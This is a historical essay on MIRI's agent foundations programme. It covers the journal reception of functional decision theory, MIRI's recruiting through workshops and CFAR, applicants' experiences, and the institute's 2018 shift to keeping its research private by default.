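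Schwarz thought the theory was wrong, but he kept this separate from his reasons for not recommending publication, saying he was rarely convinced by the papers he read anyway. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. Under FDT you refuse, because people who would refuse rarely attract blackmailers. Schwarz found this insane, since you are already being blackmailed. He judges an agent by how it does once it is in the situation, where paying is better, while Yudkowsky and Soares also count how often each kind of agent ends up there. Schwarz admitted that neither side could prove its case from neutral premises.

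His complaints as a referee were different, and several did concern wording. The authors sometimes asked what would happen if the agent took one box, and sometimes what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. On the first reading, FDT becomes a special case of causal decision theory, though they presented it as a rival. They also repeatedly said that FDT "outperforms" the other theories without giving a measure of performance that those theories' defenders would accept. They ignored similar proposals by the philosophers Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. (MIRI's 2017 version does list a work by Gauthier among its forerunners.) And they wrote as if everyone agreed that both standard theories were faulty, which the defenders of each would deny.

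Another complaint concerned the theory itself. If FDT recommends one box, then "FDT recommends two boxes" is a mathematical falsehood, and an agent who follows FDT has to work out what would be true if it held. Mathematicians make false suppositions, such as that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, the closed box would both be empty and contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They thought the difficulty was technical, because people manage to reason about how others predict them, and mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

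Schwarz denied that the journal had rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders or had broken an obscure academic convention. The main reason, he wrote, was that the presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be". He thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision. He was only one referee and could not know what the editors were thinking, but he had no obvious motive to flatter the profession, and his list is specific enough for a reader to check.

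The same theory did get into a leading journal. Soares wrote a second paper with Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois (MIRI, *New paper*, 2017). The *Journal of Philosophy* published the paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, three years after MIRI announced it (Levinstein and Soares, 2020).

In an anonymised draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares took up a puzzle that philosophers had argued over for decades. Death tells you in Damascus that he will come for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death is a perfect predictor and chose his city yesterday, and you value your life at $1,000. If you are sure you will stay, you expect Death to be in Damascus, so by causal reasoning you should flee. But once you are sure you will flee, you should stay. The philosopher James Joyce had proposed that you keep revising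 your beliefs until you no longer prefer either city. If p is the probability that you stay, this happens when 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000 × p − 1, so p = 0.5005. At that point Joyce would allow either choice. Levinstein and Soares objected that you would then sometimes pay a dollar to travel to a city where you are certain to die.

They answered Joyce within his own framework before introducing FDT. They kept the phrase "subjunctive dependence", even in the published abstract, and said near the start that they were leaving the hard question about impossible suppositions to future work. The published abstract no longer called the counterexamples to the standard theories "fatal", as the draft had, a small retreat from the kind of overstatement Schwarz had complained about.

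So a good journal published a paper on FDT despite a coined term and a gap in the theory. The most likely explanation for the papers' different outcomes is that one had an author who knew what philosophers had already said and which claims they would dispute. An outsider can acquire that knowledge or find a co-author who has it, so this barrier was lower than one would expect from the complaint about private vocabulary. But these are only two papers, with different arguments, and Schwarz estimates that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than one submission in twenty, so luck could account for much of the difference.

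Publication did not win many philosophers over to functional decision theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill wrote that many rationalists took the theory very seriously but academic decision theorists did not. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) mentions it in passing among the theories that favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but because Levinstein is an author, this is weak evidence that the idea had spread. Better wording could persuade philosophers to consider the theory, but much of the remaining resistance was to its verdicts.

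### Writing for the forum

Most discussion of agent foundations took place outside journals. Posting on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum was much quicker than journal publication, and Levinstein and Soares's paper came out three years after it was announced. But forum posts had no referees to direct authors to related work such as Gauthier's.

In one exchange between the two audiences, in 2020, a visitor to Schwarz's blog told him about a LessWrong comment that people there regarded highly but the visitor found confusing. Its author argued that a person facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction, and that refusing to pay would make this likely. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself. He could see what the author probably meant, but he found no argument for why it should matter to a rational choice. They disagreed even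 though everyone involved understood the vocabulary well enough by then.

In 2026 a LessWrong writer who had studied French theory at college complained that agent foundations could read like continental philosophy, particularly the work of Jacques Lacan, the psychoanalyst who wrote about desire in invented algebra. The writer argued that readers enjoy decoding such work and feel clever afterwards, but that theories built on other theories lose their connection to anything one could check. The writer blamed Yudkowsky's fondness for metaphor and a forum where loose ideas and rigorous research appear side by side and look much the same.

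One commenter pointed out that the Sequences are not agent foundations research, and that Yudkowsky's technical articles, such as one on ontology identification, are short and contain no stories. The same commenter cited the work on logical induction and the Löbian obstacle, and listed researchers whose work did not fit the description, including Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth. Another noticed that the writer was accusing the field of both too little rigour and too much formalism. The counterexamples are convincing for the technical papers, which the 2016 reviewers could recognise as mathematics despite their complaints. The comparison better fits a newcomer's experience of the forum, where readers need some background to know which posts to take seriously.

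A commenter who had lectured on the field at a university in Tokyo knew of hardly any attempt to test its theories on language models, for example by checking whether a chatbot revises its beliefs as one of them describes. Researchers had been developing mathematics that should apply to any agent since 2014, and since 2022 they had had language models that could at least imitate one. The commenter thought this criticism, which clearer writing would not answer, probably deserved its own post, but left it in the comments because it was intimidating to imagine how the people it criticised would react.

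## 2013–2020: Recruiting through workshops and acquaintances

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. It looked for more researchers mainly by holding research workshops, where about ten people worked together on its open problems, usually for a week in Berkeley. Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials so that newcomers could follow. The workshops also let MIRI see how each participant worked.

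MIRI's *2013 in Review*, by Muehlhauser, reports that five workshops brought in 35 different researchers that year. Fifteen had doctorates, mostly in mathematics, and three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. Between June and December, MIRI received 227 serious applications to attend. By the end of the year it had processed 180 of them and judged 60 applicants promising, 23 of whom came to a workshop. MIRI had had little or no previous contact with about half of those 23, or roughly a third of the year's participants.

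That is a lot of interest in an institute with one full-time researcher, and it counts against the idea that the culture deterred nearly everyone from applying. Muehlhauser did not give the share of applicants who already knew someone at MIRI, so it is unclear from the figures whether acquaintances had a better chance.

The workshops were less successful at starting research elsewhere. Muehlhauser had hoped that participants would go home and work on the problems independently, but fewer did than he expected. Almost all were under 30 and had published little, and he wanted more experienced people. The most common complaint he heard from such people was that MIRI's work was too informal, or too unclear to be worth the effort of understanding.

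Muehlhauser had also found academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described, so he thought researchers could present the problems as ordinary logic or economics to people with no interest in AI risk. This was hard to combine in practice with his view that people without that interest could work all day on something close to MIRI's problems and produce nothing MIRI could use. The most useful contributors so far had all been thinking about Friendly AI. An institute that believes this has a reason to prefer people who already share its concerns, even if it has nothing against outsiders.

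### From workshop to job

MIRI hired two Friendly AI researchers in early 2014 (MIRI, 2014) and four more in 2015. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists five of these six as participants before they joined: Benya Fallenstein, Nate Soares, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. The sixth, Jessica Taylor, first appears in 2016, when she was already on the staff. By October 2016 MIRI had signed up two more people, Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász, who had both attended workshops in 2013. Seven of the eight had therefore spent days working with MIRI's people before getting a permanent job.

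Some recruits had other ties. According to MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015), Critch was a cofounder of CFAR as well as a mathematician and former trader. Soares took a more open route. While working at Google, he taught himself enough mathematics for a 2013 workshop from textbooks on MIRI's public list of recommended courses. He was running the institute within three years.

The workshops, which lasted several days, also reached people who never joined the staff. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge came to one in November 2013, before co-writing the paper on proof-checking software that did best with Open Philanthropy's reviewers. Ben Levinstein, then at Oxford, came to one in August 2015, two years before MIRI announced his decision theory paper with Soares. These were the two papers that academics received best, and both men had standing in an existing field.

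The workshops varied in how open they were to newcomers. Everyone at the May 2014 workshop had attended an earlier one, as had most participants in November 2016. In between, MIRI held six introductory workshops in summer 2015, and in 2016 it co-hosted a series that drew 14 to 20 people at a time from universities and companies. In March 2017 it ran a weekend on agent foundations for people who had not worked with it much before.

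Local reading groups called MIRIx were a less demanding way to begin. MIRI paid for the food, and members met to talk about its research. In February 2015, Sam Eisenstat told a LessWrong group's mailing list that the next meeting would discuss logical uncertainty (*Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, 2015). He attended an introductory workshop that May while working at Twitter, and by April 2017 he was on MIRI's staff. His path was close to the intended one, though it began on a mailing list for LessWrong readers.

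The summer fellows programme took more time. MIRI's *2016 Summer Program Recap* (2016) describes a 16-day course for 14 people, who ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors. It began with four days at a CFAR retreat. The participants then rested for a day, spent two days on MIRI's research agenda, and worked together on research topics for three days. MIRI had gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the previous year's programme.

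By 2019 the programme had a closing date, interviews and a waiting list, like a university summer school. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) promised free food and lodging at CFAR's venue on the Californian coast, and asked participants to stay on site and keep the period free of major appointments and deadlines. The course still combined research with CFAR's reasoning techniques, so anyone interested only in the mathematics would have had to take both. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) listed "Doing rationality inside a human brain" first among the skills the course aimed to improve.

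### CFAR as a hiring ground

In 2018 MIRI wanted more programmers and engineers for new lines of research, and referred to a "much wider pool" of candidates (MIRI 2018). To find them, MIRI and CFAR started a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). A CFAR staff member, commenting on Milchior's *AIRCS Workshop*, said there had been about nine workshops a year since February 2018, with about 15 participants each. MIRI paid participants' expenses. About half the teaching was on rationality and half on alignment.

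MIRI (2019) reported that its hires and job trials were "typically drawn" from AIRCS. Its research team had grown by eight in two years and was about to reach 20, including one person on a six-month trial. According to CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019), MIRI had hired six AIRCS participants by that December. AIRCS had held nine workshops a year, with about 250 places, so MIRI hired roughly one participant in 40. Twelve participants, including MIRI's hires, had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR thought AIRCS had played a real part in nine of those moves.

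Most of this growth was probably outside agent foundations. AIRCS was designed to find programmers, and much of MIRI's work by then was in the programming language Haskell. The summer fellows programme, which MIRI described as the one for mathematicians, ran once a year.

CFAR also counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, two university centres and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Thirty-eight had attended a workshop that CFAR ran alone or jointly, and CFAR believed that workshops had helped bring at least 15 of them into the field. The gap between the two numbers suggests that many were already on their way into the field when they attended, and that the workshops were a place for them to meet colleagues.

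During a public argument about MIRI and CFAR in October 2021, one commenter guessed that CFAR was about 60 per cent a hiring ground for MIRI. Anna Salamon, the head of CFAR, replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. MIRI had sponsored AIRCS to staff particular research programmes, which it had since ended. A former CFAR employee said that from 2015 to 2018 most of CFAR's work had nothing to do with recruiting for MIRI, although it ran some programmes for that purpose and looked out for promising people at its ordinary workshops. According to the same employee, AIRCS then began as a side project and grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. This is consistent with CFAR's own figures, which show that AIRCS took about a third of its staff time in 2018 and 2019 and, together with the summer fellows programme, made up about half of the workshops.

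The claim about LessWrong is less well supported. Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI by late 2017, wrote that a LessWrong moderator told her and others in 2018 that the site was primarily a recruiting funnel for MIRI, and that someone else from the same circle confirmed this was a common opinion. Her account is second-hand, and opinions about the site's purpose are weak evidence of its effect. But the institute had already publicly called LessWrong a key recruiting venue in its review of 2009, though most people who used the site never applied for anything.

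Because of the overlap, an outsider who tried several seemingly separate ways into the field would meet the same few people. Someone who disliked CFAR's workshops had fewer ways left to meet MIRI's researchers.

### Two applicants who did not get in

Arthur Milchior, a French logician, had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and the Sequences. He had skimmed many of MIRI's articles but still did not know what its staff did all day. In February 2019 Yudkowsky shared a post by Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's recruiter, addressed to software engineers in effective altruism. Members of this movement try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Shlegeris urged all of these engineers to apply to MIRI if they could imagine wanting to work there. Milchior did not quite fit the description but applied for an internship anyway.

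He took an online programming quiz, had two hour-long calls with a MIRI researcher, and did a two-day programming task. MIRI paid him more for every two hours of the task than a French doctoral student earns in a day. It then flew him to California for an AIRCS workshop.

Milchior was both a participant and a candidate at the workshop. In one exercise, called circling, people sat together and described their feelings. In others, he had to apply CFAR's techniques to a personal problem, and his biggest problem was that he had no salary. The staff helping him with it might also have a say in whether he got one. He found this "extremely awkward" and said so to Shlegeris, who agreed but saw no way to avoid it. Milchior also said openly that he was not convinced the risk from AI was as high as the staff believed, and one of them told him that his questions showed he did not understand it. MIRI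 turned him down half a week after the workshop.

Shlegeris replied in the comments that Milchior was really smart and had done well on the task. Before the workshop, Shlegeris's best guess had been that Milchior would not fit at MIRI straight away, because of "insufficient background in AI safety". The invitation was a gamble that did not succeed. Shlegeris also thought that Milchior had misunderstood several people, and that being asked to be as honest as possible was a bad description of circling. Salamon added that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme, and that CFAR kept adjusting it to reduce the awkwardness.

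Milchior accepted some of the corrections and insisted that his account was mostly positive. He had wanted to write what he would have liked to read before he applied. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to his account, which suggests that MIRI was not trying to hide its hiring process.

This is good evidence that familiarity with the field's ideas counted for a lot, even for a programming job. It is less clear whether that was unreasonable. Many employers want background knowledge, and MIRI spent money on someone it expected to lack it. But Milchior specialised in logic and automata theory, and he was the sort of person agent foundations needed more of. Four days of workshop were apparently enough for MIRI to decide against him, although Soares thought it took far longer to pass on MIRI's mathematical intuitions.

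The second applicant had less contact with MIRI. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next*, Viktoriya described applying from Russia in February 2020 for a software engineering post, hoping to become a researcher later. The company that ran the quiz told her she had done particularly well. Shlegeris sent her a rejection the same day, but included a list of tasks, each about a week's work, that could get her back into the process. She did one and he was impressed. Two months later he wrote that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that MIRI would contact her when it resumed.

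Viktoriya heard nothing more. When she tried to reapply, an automatic reply sent her back to the same quiz, so in early 2021 she asked on LessWrong, in *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, why the job was still on the website. Shlegeris gave her general advice on finding safety jobs. Salamon offered to talk, but did not answer the two messages Viktoriya then sent. Viktoriya took a job in Germany, later moved to the United States and got into a training programme for alignment researchers.

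Viktoriya noticed that MIRI had hired at least three other people in the meantime. She concluded that it had probably stopped needing programmers by the time she applied, and that the pandemic was an excuse. A former MIRI staff member gave a more mundane explanation. MIRI logged its applicants, but nobody checked whether any had been forgotten, and people the staff were unsure how to judge often waited a long time or never got an answer. Nobody had prioritised the public pages either, and the MIRIx page still listed an organiser in Canberra who, as far as the staff member knew, now lived in Britain.

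Other commenters pointed out that large technology companies also keep candidates waiting for months. So the neglect was not aimed at outsiders, but it probably hurt them more. An applicant living in Berkeley could have asked someone at a party whether the job still existed. Viktoriya, who was in Russia, missed an American visa deadline while waiting for a reply and at one point wondered whether MIRI was trying to keep outsiders away.

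### Two who did

Shlegeris had himself started by answering an advertisement. In 2017, while working as the first engineer at Triplebyte, the company whose quiz MIRI later used, he applied for a MIRI internship. He got an offer but would have had to leave his job to take it. Some months later he resigned anyway, studied machine learning and volunteered for MIRI, interviewing its technical candidates. MIRI then offered him a full-time job, which he accepted after a month's trial at OpenAI did not lead to an offer.

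Shlegeris has said that he joined without a strong view about why MIRI's research made sense. Soares had deeply impressed him, Yudkowsky seemed very clever, and his programming experience was useful to MIRI. Milchior did not understand the research plan either. MIRI knew Shlegeris better, having worked with him for months before it made the offer, but that was not the only difference between the two. Shlegeris was already committed to effective altruism, while Milchior doubted that the danger was serious.

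Edward Kmett was already well known among Haskell programmers when he joined MIRI in 2018, and MIRI left him free to pursue his existing interest in programming languages that are both fast and reliable. A commenter on Milchior's post thought MIRI would have been excited to have him even if he didn't consider its project terribly important. Kmett replied that this was close to the truth, though he had been taking MIRI's goals on board and looking for obstacles he could remove. He added that he had read LessWrong for a long time without commenting.

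So MIRI could accept some disagreement from people who had proved their ability elsewhere, but few people in agent foundations had done so.

### What it costs to check a stranger

Agent foundations lacked most of the evidence a mathematics department uses to choose a lecturer. It had no degrees and few journal papers, and nearly everyone who could write a specialist's reference already worked with MIRI. In MIRI's (2016) online question session, Soares said he wanted people with the "right kinds of math/CS intuitions" for turning informal problems into formal ones, and that he had not found these to go with seniority. The ideal researcher would also have their own picture of how to solve the whole alignment problem. Both qualities are hard to see in a CV, and after 2018 MIRI's secrecy made it even harder for candidates to show them.

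The remaining options are to work with someone for a while or to trust a person who has. Alex Altair described this problem when he told Transformer that strangers take more vetting than people he knows. In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he reported that he chose three people from 14 applications and automatically gave a fourth place to someone he had worked with before. The applicants fell into two fairly clear groups, those who already belonged in spirit to the LessWrong world and those who were applying to anything connected with AI. He turned some people away because they were too advanced for him to help.

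An invented example shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose 1,000 strangers apply, of whom 1 per cent are suitable, and friends of the staff recommend 20 people, of whom 20 per cent are suitable. Suppose also that the only reliable test is a 40-hour trial.

| | Strangers | Referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 20 |
| Suitable people | 10 | 4 |
| Hours to try everyone | 40,000 | 800 |
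| Hours per suitable person | 4,000 | 200 |

Referrals are 20 times cheaper, so even an unprejudiced small group would start with them. But it would find only four people and never try the ten suitable strangers, so to outsiders it would look the same as a clique hiring its friends.

A short first test reduces the time needed to find suitable strangers. If a one-hour quiz passes eight of the ten suitable strangers and only 10 per cent of the other 990, the group runs 107 trials. The total is 1,000 hours of quizzes plus 4,280 hours of trials, or 660 hours for each suitable person found. That is still more time than a referral takes, but a group that has run out of referrals might well accept it. MIRI used such a test for programmers. Nobody had one for the kind of judgement Soares described, so considering strangers still took the most time in theoretical research.

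Until 2018, MIRI also required an "extremely close fit" on research taste, which further increased the time needed to find a suitable stranger. If that requirement halved the number of suitable strangers in the example, finding each one would take 8,000 hours without the quiz. It would rule out a smaller share of referred candidates, since people tend to recommend others who think as they do.

Hiring through acquaintances can still widen a group's circle, because each new person knows different people. MIRI called Kmett a huge help in recruiting through his connections in functional programming and type theory, where it had known fewer people before he joined.

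## 2017–2020: Research kept private by default

In 2017, while MIRI was looking for more people, it began sharing less of its research with outsiders. Its senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would probably arrive sooner than they had expected. MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that it would start some exploratory projects and keep them private until at least late that year. Its staff did not know whether the results might also help others build more powerful AI. MIRI acknowledged that writing up results takes researchers' time, but said that the benefits often justify it.

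On 22 November 2018 MIRI made most of its research private by default, and expected to release results mainly when doing so would help safety in a specific way. MIRI had also become less keen on writing. Soares now thought researchers would reach important insights faster if they did not have to explain themselves to a wide audience.

### Why MIRI closed its research

The new projects included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains most modern AI systems by gradually adjusting their internal numbers to reduce errors. Soares thought a powerful AI made this way would be too opaque to align. He, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had ideas for a replacement whose workings people could follow from the start.

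Soares gave five reasons for secrecy. One was that MIRI was in a hurry, because it thought AGI might destroy humanity and did not know how much time was left. Another was that half-formed ideas were of little use to anyone else. He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it had written them. He also thought researchers would concentrate better if they stopped imagining how their work looked to others, though he did not consider this a major benefit on its own.

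The fourth reason was that MIRI's ideas might help people build dangerous AI. Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why he could not rule this out. In interval arithmetic, a program stores each number as a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of "between 4 and 9" is "between 2 and 3". This shows how large an error could be, but it does not make calculations faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. But they might instead be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of methods that can. A theory of safe AI might open up new ways of building AI years later, and nobody could tell in advance which ideas would do so.

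The fifth reason was that this worry made researchers shy away from having ideas at all. The worry extended even to very abstract work. Anna Salamon recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although the theory involved no practical engineering. Researchers reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy they could tell colleagues about an idea at once and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

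The evidence for freer thinking was the researchers' own impression, and Soares did not compare their output in open and closed settings. There was also a tension between haste and the fear of helping AI developers, because haste matters most if AGI is close, and developers would then have little time to use MIRI's theories. Soares recognized this, but replied that people at MIRI disagreed about the timing and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

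### Faraday's notes and Maxwell's equations

Soares defended the policy with an example from the history of physics. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects, but needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to express the intuitions that guided him. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced them to a few equations. Soares thought MIRI's current research was, at best, like Faraday's journal. Most scientists could safely ignore the journal and wait for the equations, so Faraday had no need to promote it.

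This is a good argument against advertising rough work, but a poor one for withholding it. Soares himself says that Maxwell found the equations "by reading Faraday's work". Faraday published his *Experimental Researches in Electricity* as he went, and Maxwell, who was 40 years younger and had never worked with him, read them as a young Cambridge graduate. If Faraday had kept his results inside the laboratory, only someone he had already hired could have done what Maxwell did.

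Soares's other example, Archimedes, is worse for his case. Archimedes used methods close to calculus about two thousand years before anyone formalized it. Later mathematicians could study his finished proofs, but the book explaining how he found his results was lost for centuries. A scholar identified a copy in 1906, long after other people had invented calculus without it.

When Rob Bensinger posted the announcement on LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Donald Hobson commented that he expected many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not researchers yet. He argued that a bright young person who might join MIRI in five years would be reading its work now, even rough scraps, to see whether they could contribute. Hobson agreed that MIRI should wait to publish until it was confident that the material was safe. Soares's comparison with Faraday does not help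 MIRI judge safety, because he used it only to argue that rough ideas are of little use to others.

### The costs MIRI expected

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, with fewer chances to try out collaborations. It would also lose feedback from researchers elsewhere, who would no longer benefit from its insights. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. Soares said MIRI would work hard to offset the damage to recruitment, and he was not very worried about slowing other researchers down, but he expected the other drawbacks to take full effect.

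He acknowledged that losing collaboration with outsiders who cared about the same problems was "a real cost". He invited them to get in touch and perhaps join MIRI, but this was a poor substitute for a paper for anyone who could not move to Berkeley.

The policy affected Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI does. He had already shown he could do alignment research by tying for first place with two MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, in the fourth round of a public competition. He commented under Bensinger's post that it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, but he understood MIRI's reasons and thought the policy might be beneficial.

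Another commenter saw some value in separate efforts. NASA has had three teams write the same software independently, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. But this works only if someone eventually compares the results.

Other readers were divided. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building a field but sensible for an institute that cared only about research progress. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea.

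Axios covered the policy in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, calling MIRI the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step was useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own publishing.

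In February 2019, three months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of about $2.65 million over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. In 2020 it gave MIRI $4.38 million. MIRI's largest funder was evidently willing to pay for work that the public could not see, so these grants don't show the harm to fundraising that Soares had feared.

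### How much of agent foundations stayed public

Soares wrote that research on agent foundations would continue "in parallel" with the new directions. The policy of keeping work private extended beyond the new software projects, and *2018 in Review* (2019) described it as applying to MIRI's research overall. More of MIRI's 2018 work had stayed private than Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had expected. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) adds that most of the work in MIRI's other research programmes was also private by default, and that its public work was unrepresentative. MIRI gave no separate figure for agent foundations.

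Some important theory still came out. Garrabrant and Demski presented "Embedded Agency" as slides and blog posts in 2018 and, according to MIRI's *Revisions*, as a paper in February 2019. Standard theories treat an agent as if it stood outside its environment, as a player sits outside a video game. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it is too small to hold a complete model of that world. It also has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. "Embedded Agency" recast the whole agent foundations agenda as different ways of attacking this one difficulty.

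Garrabrant also wrote a set of exercises to teach newcomers the field's main ideas and tools. In 2020 he published Cartesian frames, a way to describe a situation without deciding beforehand where the agent ends and its environment begins. That year Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners whose list of possible worlds may leave out the real one. Newcomers could therefore still find plenty to read on the Alignment Forum.

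But at least one result that outsiders would have wanted is missing from MIRI's list of publications, which runs to 2025. In 2018 Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which is about trusting a successor and gives rise to the Löbian obstacle. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". MIRI still called it forthcoming in its review of 2018.

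MIRI's yearly forecasts also became less useful. The institute had been predicting its public progress in each area on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), then scoring the results. These are Garrabrant's predictions and scores for 2018.

| Research area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Modelling a world that contains the agent | 3 | 1 |
| Delegating to successors and other agents | 2 | 1 |
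| Keeping an agent's parts from conflicting | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

A low score could mean that researchers had found little or that MIRI had kept their findings private. MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It also made no predictions for 2019, because it could not easily tell what it would release. Because of the policy, outsiders lost one of their few ways to follow the programme's progress.

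The publication list on MIRI's website covers a longer period. This is the number of papers MIRI files under each year.

| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 22 |
| 2014 | 17 |
| 2015 | 14 |
| 2016 | 12 |
| 2017 | 7 |
| 2018 | 2 |
| 2019 | 3 |
| 2020 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 |

The number had been falling for years before MIRI announced its 2018 policy, so the policy cannot explain most of the drop. The private projects that began in 2017 may explain some of it. In spring 2017, Soares predicted fewer new public results than in 2015 and 2016, partly because of how MIRI was dividing its researchers' time. He expected logical uncertainty and a closely related area to score 2, down from 5 in both those years.

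The count is a rough measure because it mixes short technical notes with major papers, includes work by associates and work on other subjects, and leaves out forum posts. MIRI's review of 2018 mentions about 30 public write-ups, nearly all of them posts. An academic who read only papers would have seen MIRI almost disappear, while a regular LessWrong reader would have noticed much less change.

That difference also affected who could get a job at MIRI. MIRI (2018) advised people who wanted to work on agent foundations to discuss the problems on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum or at a local MIRIx group. It generally hired people it got to know there, on visits or at events such as the summer fellows programme. Secrecy left this route partly open, because there were still posts to discuss. Secrecy did more harm to logicians who would have discovered MIRI through a paper in their own field.

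### The rule against asking colleagues

Secrecy also affected people inside MIRI. Jessica Taylor, in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), recalled that it became very secretive at about the time its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Taylor was one of the five authors of the logical induction paper. She wrote that many colleagues had secret projects, about which she learned almost nothing. MIRI told her and other researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. (The rule is a small part of her essay, which is mostly about the working culture and its effects on people's mental health.)

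Commenters argued about the rule. One thought that secrecy among colleagues seemed "nuts", because people who understood the danger of AI needed to talk freely to stay ahead of those who did not. Another pointed out that such rules are ordinary in military and intelligence work, where employees sometimes cannot admit that a project exists. Defenders added that dividing up information limits the damage when a trustworthy person slips up, and that it may be too late to make rules once an organisation has a dangerous secret.

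Taylor replied that the rule protected very little, because it hid only who had a secret project, and nobody could work out an AI technique from that. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying what it was. She inferred that the real motive might be to control people by isolating them.

Her practical objection is convincing, but it does not establish the motive. An organisation may adopt a clumsy rule because it is easy to apply. One commenter had the impression that many researchers liked keeping quiet because it saved them from working out what they could safely say. Taylor answered that the rule was compulsory.

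The rule is also hard to reconcile with one of the reasons Soares gave for secrecy in 2018, that it let colleagues share ideas with each other before worrying about the risks. Taylor had left by then, and MIRI may have relaxed the rule in the meantime. If her account is right, even a co-author of MIRI's best-known mathematical result could not find out what many of her colleagues were doing in 2017.

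By late 2019 the policy seems to have been fairly flexible. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019), Evan Hubinger wrote that he and MIRI had agreed to exempt his research, which was on prosaic alignment (aligning AI systems built with current machine-learning methods). Soares commented under the post that if everyone involved in a research programme thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without a lot of bureaucracy. He wrote that the policy was there "to enable researchers", and he did not want it to annoy them. But he also warned that machine-learning researchers face social pressure to publish and may decide too quickly that their work is safe.

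If the policy worked this way in practice, Garrabrant and Demski could publish theory because they wanted to. But secrecy still made recruiting awkward. When Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's recruiter, held an online question session in 2019, he had to say that he could not answer many questions about his technical work, probably including some that a person deciding whether to leave a job for MIRI would have asked.

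### Ten hires and a failed project

At the end of 2017 MIRI (2017) set out to hire around ten new research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. By November 2018 it had hired two. The following spring it reported a third and lowered its most likely total to between six and eight. By the end of 2019 it had hired eight and expected a ninth in February 2020, so it came close to its target while keeping its main projects secret.

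That counts against the idea that secrecy crippled recruitment. Still, MIRI might have hired more people, or different ones, if it had been open about its research. Its spending also rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to around $6 million in 2019, and part of the increase went on higher salaries, paid internships and free workshops, which made the job more attractive. Over the same period, MIRI relaxed its requirements for research taste.

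The result is even weaker evidence about agent foundations, where MIRI said it was hiring "at a much slower pace". There was plenty of interest just before the announcement. More than 170 people applied for 30 places on the 2018 summer fellows programme, compared with 50 for 20 places a year earlier. MIRI gave no applicant figure for 2019, which would have been the most direct test of whether secrecy put mathematicians off.

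The secret research went badly. In its review of 2018, MIRI described progress on the new directions as steady and significant, though slower than it would have liked. A year later Soares still reported steady progress, but he had expected more exciting results by then and was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusion. In December 2020 he wrote in MIRI's strategy update that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

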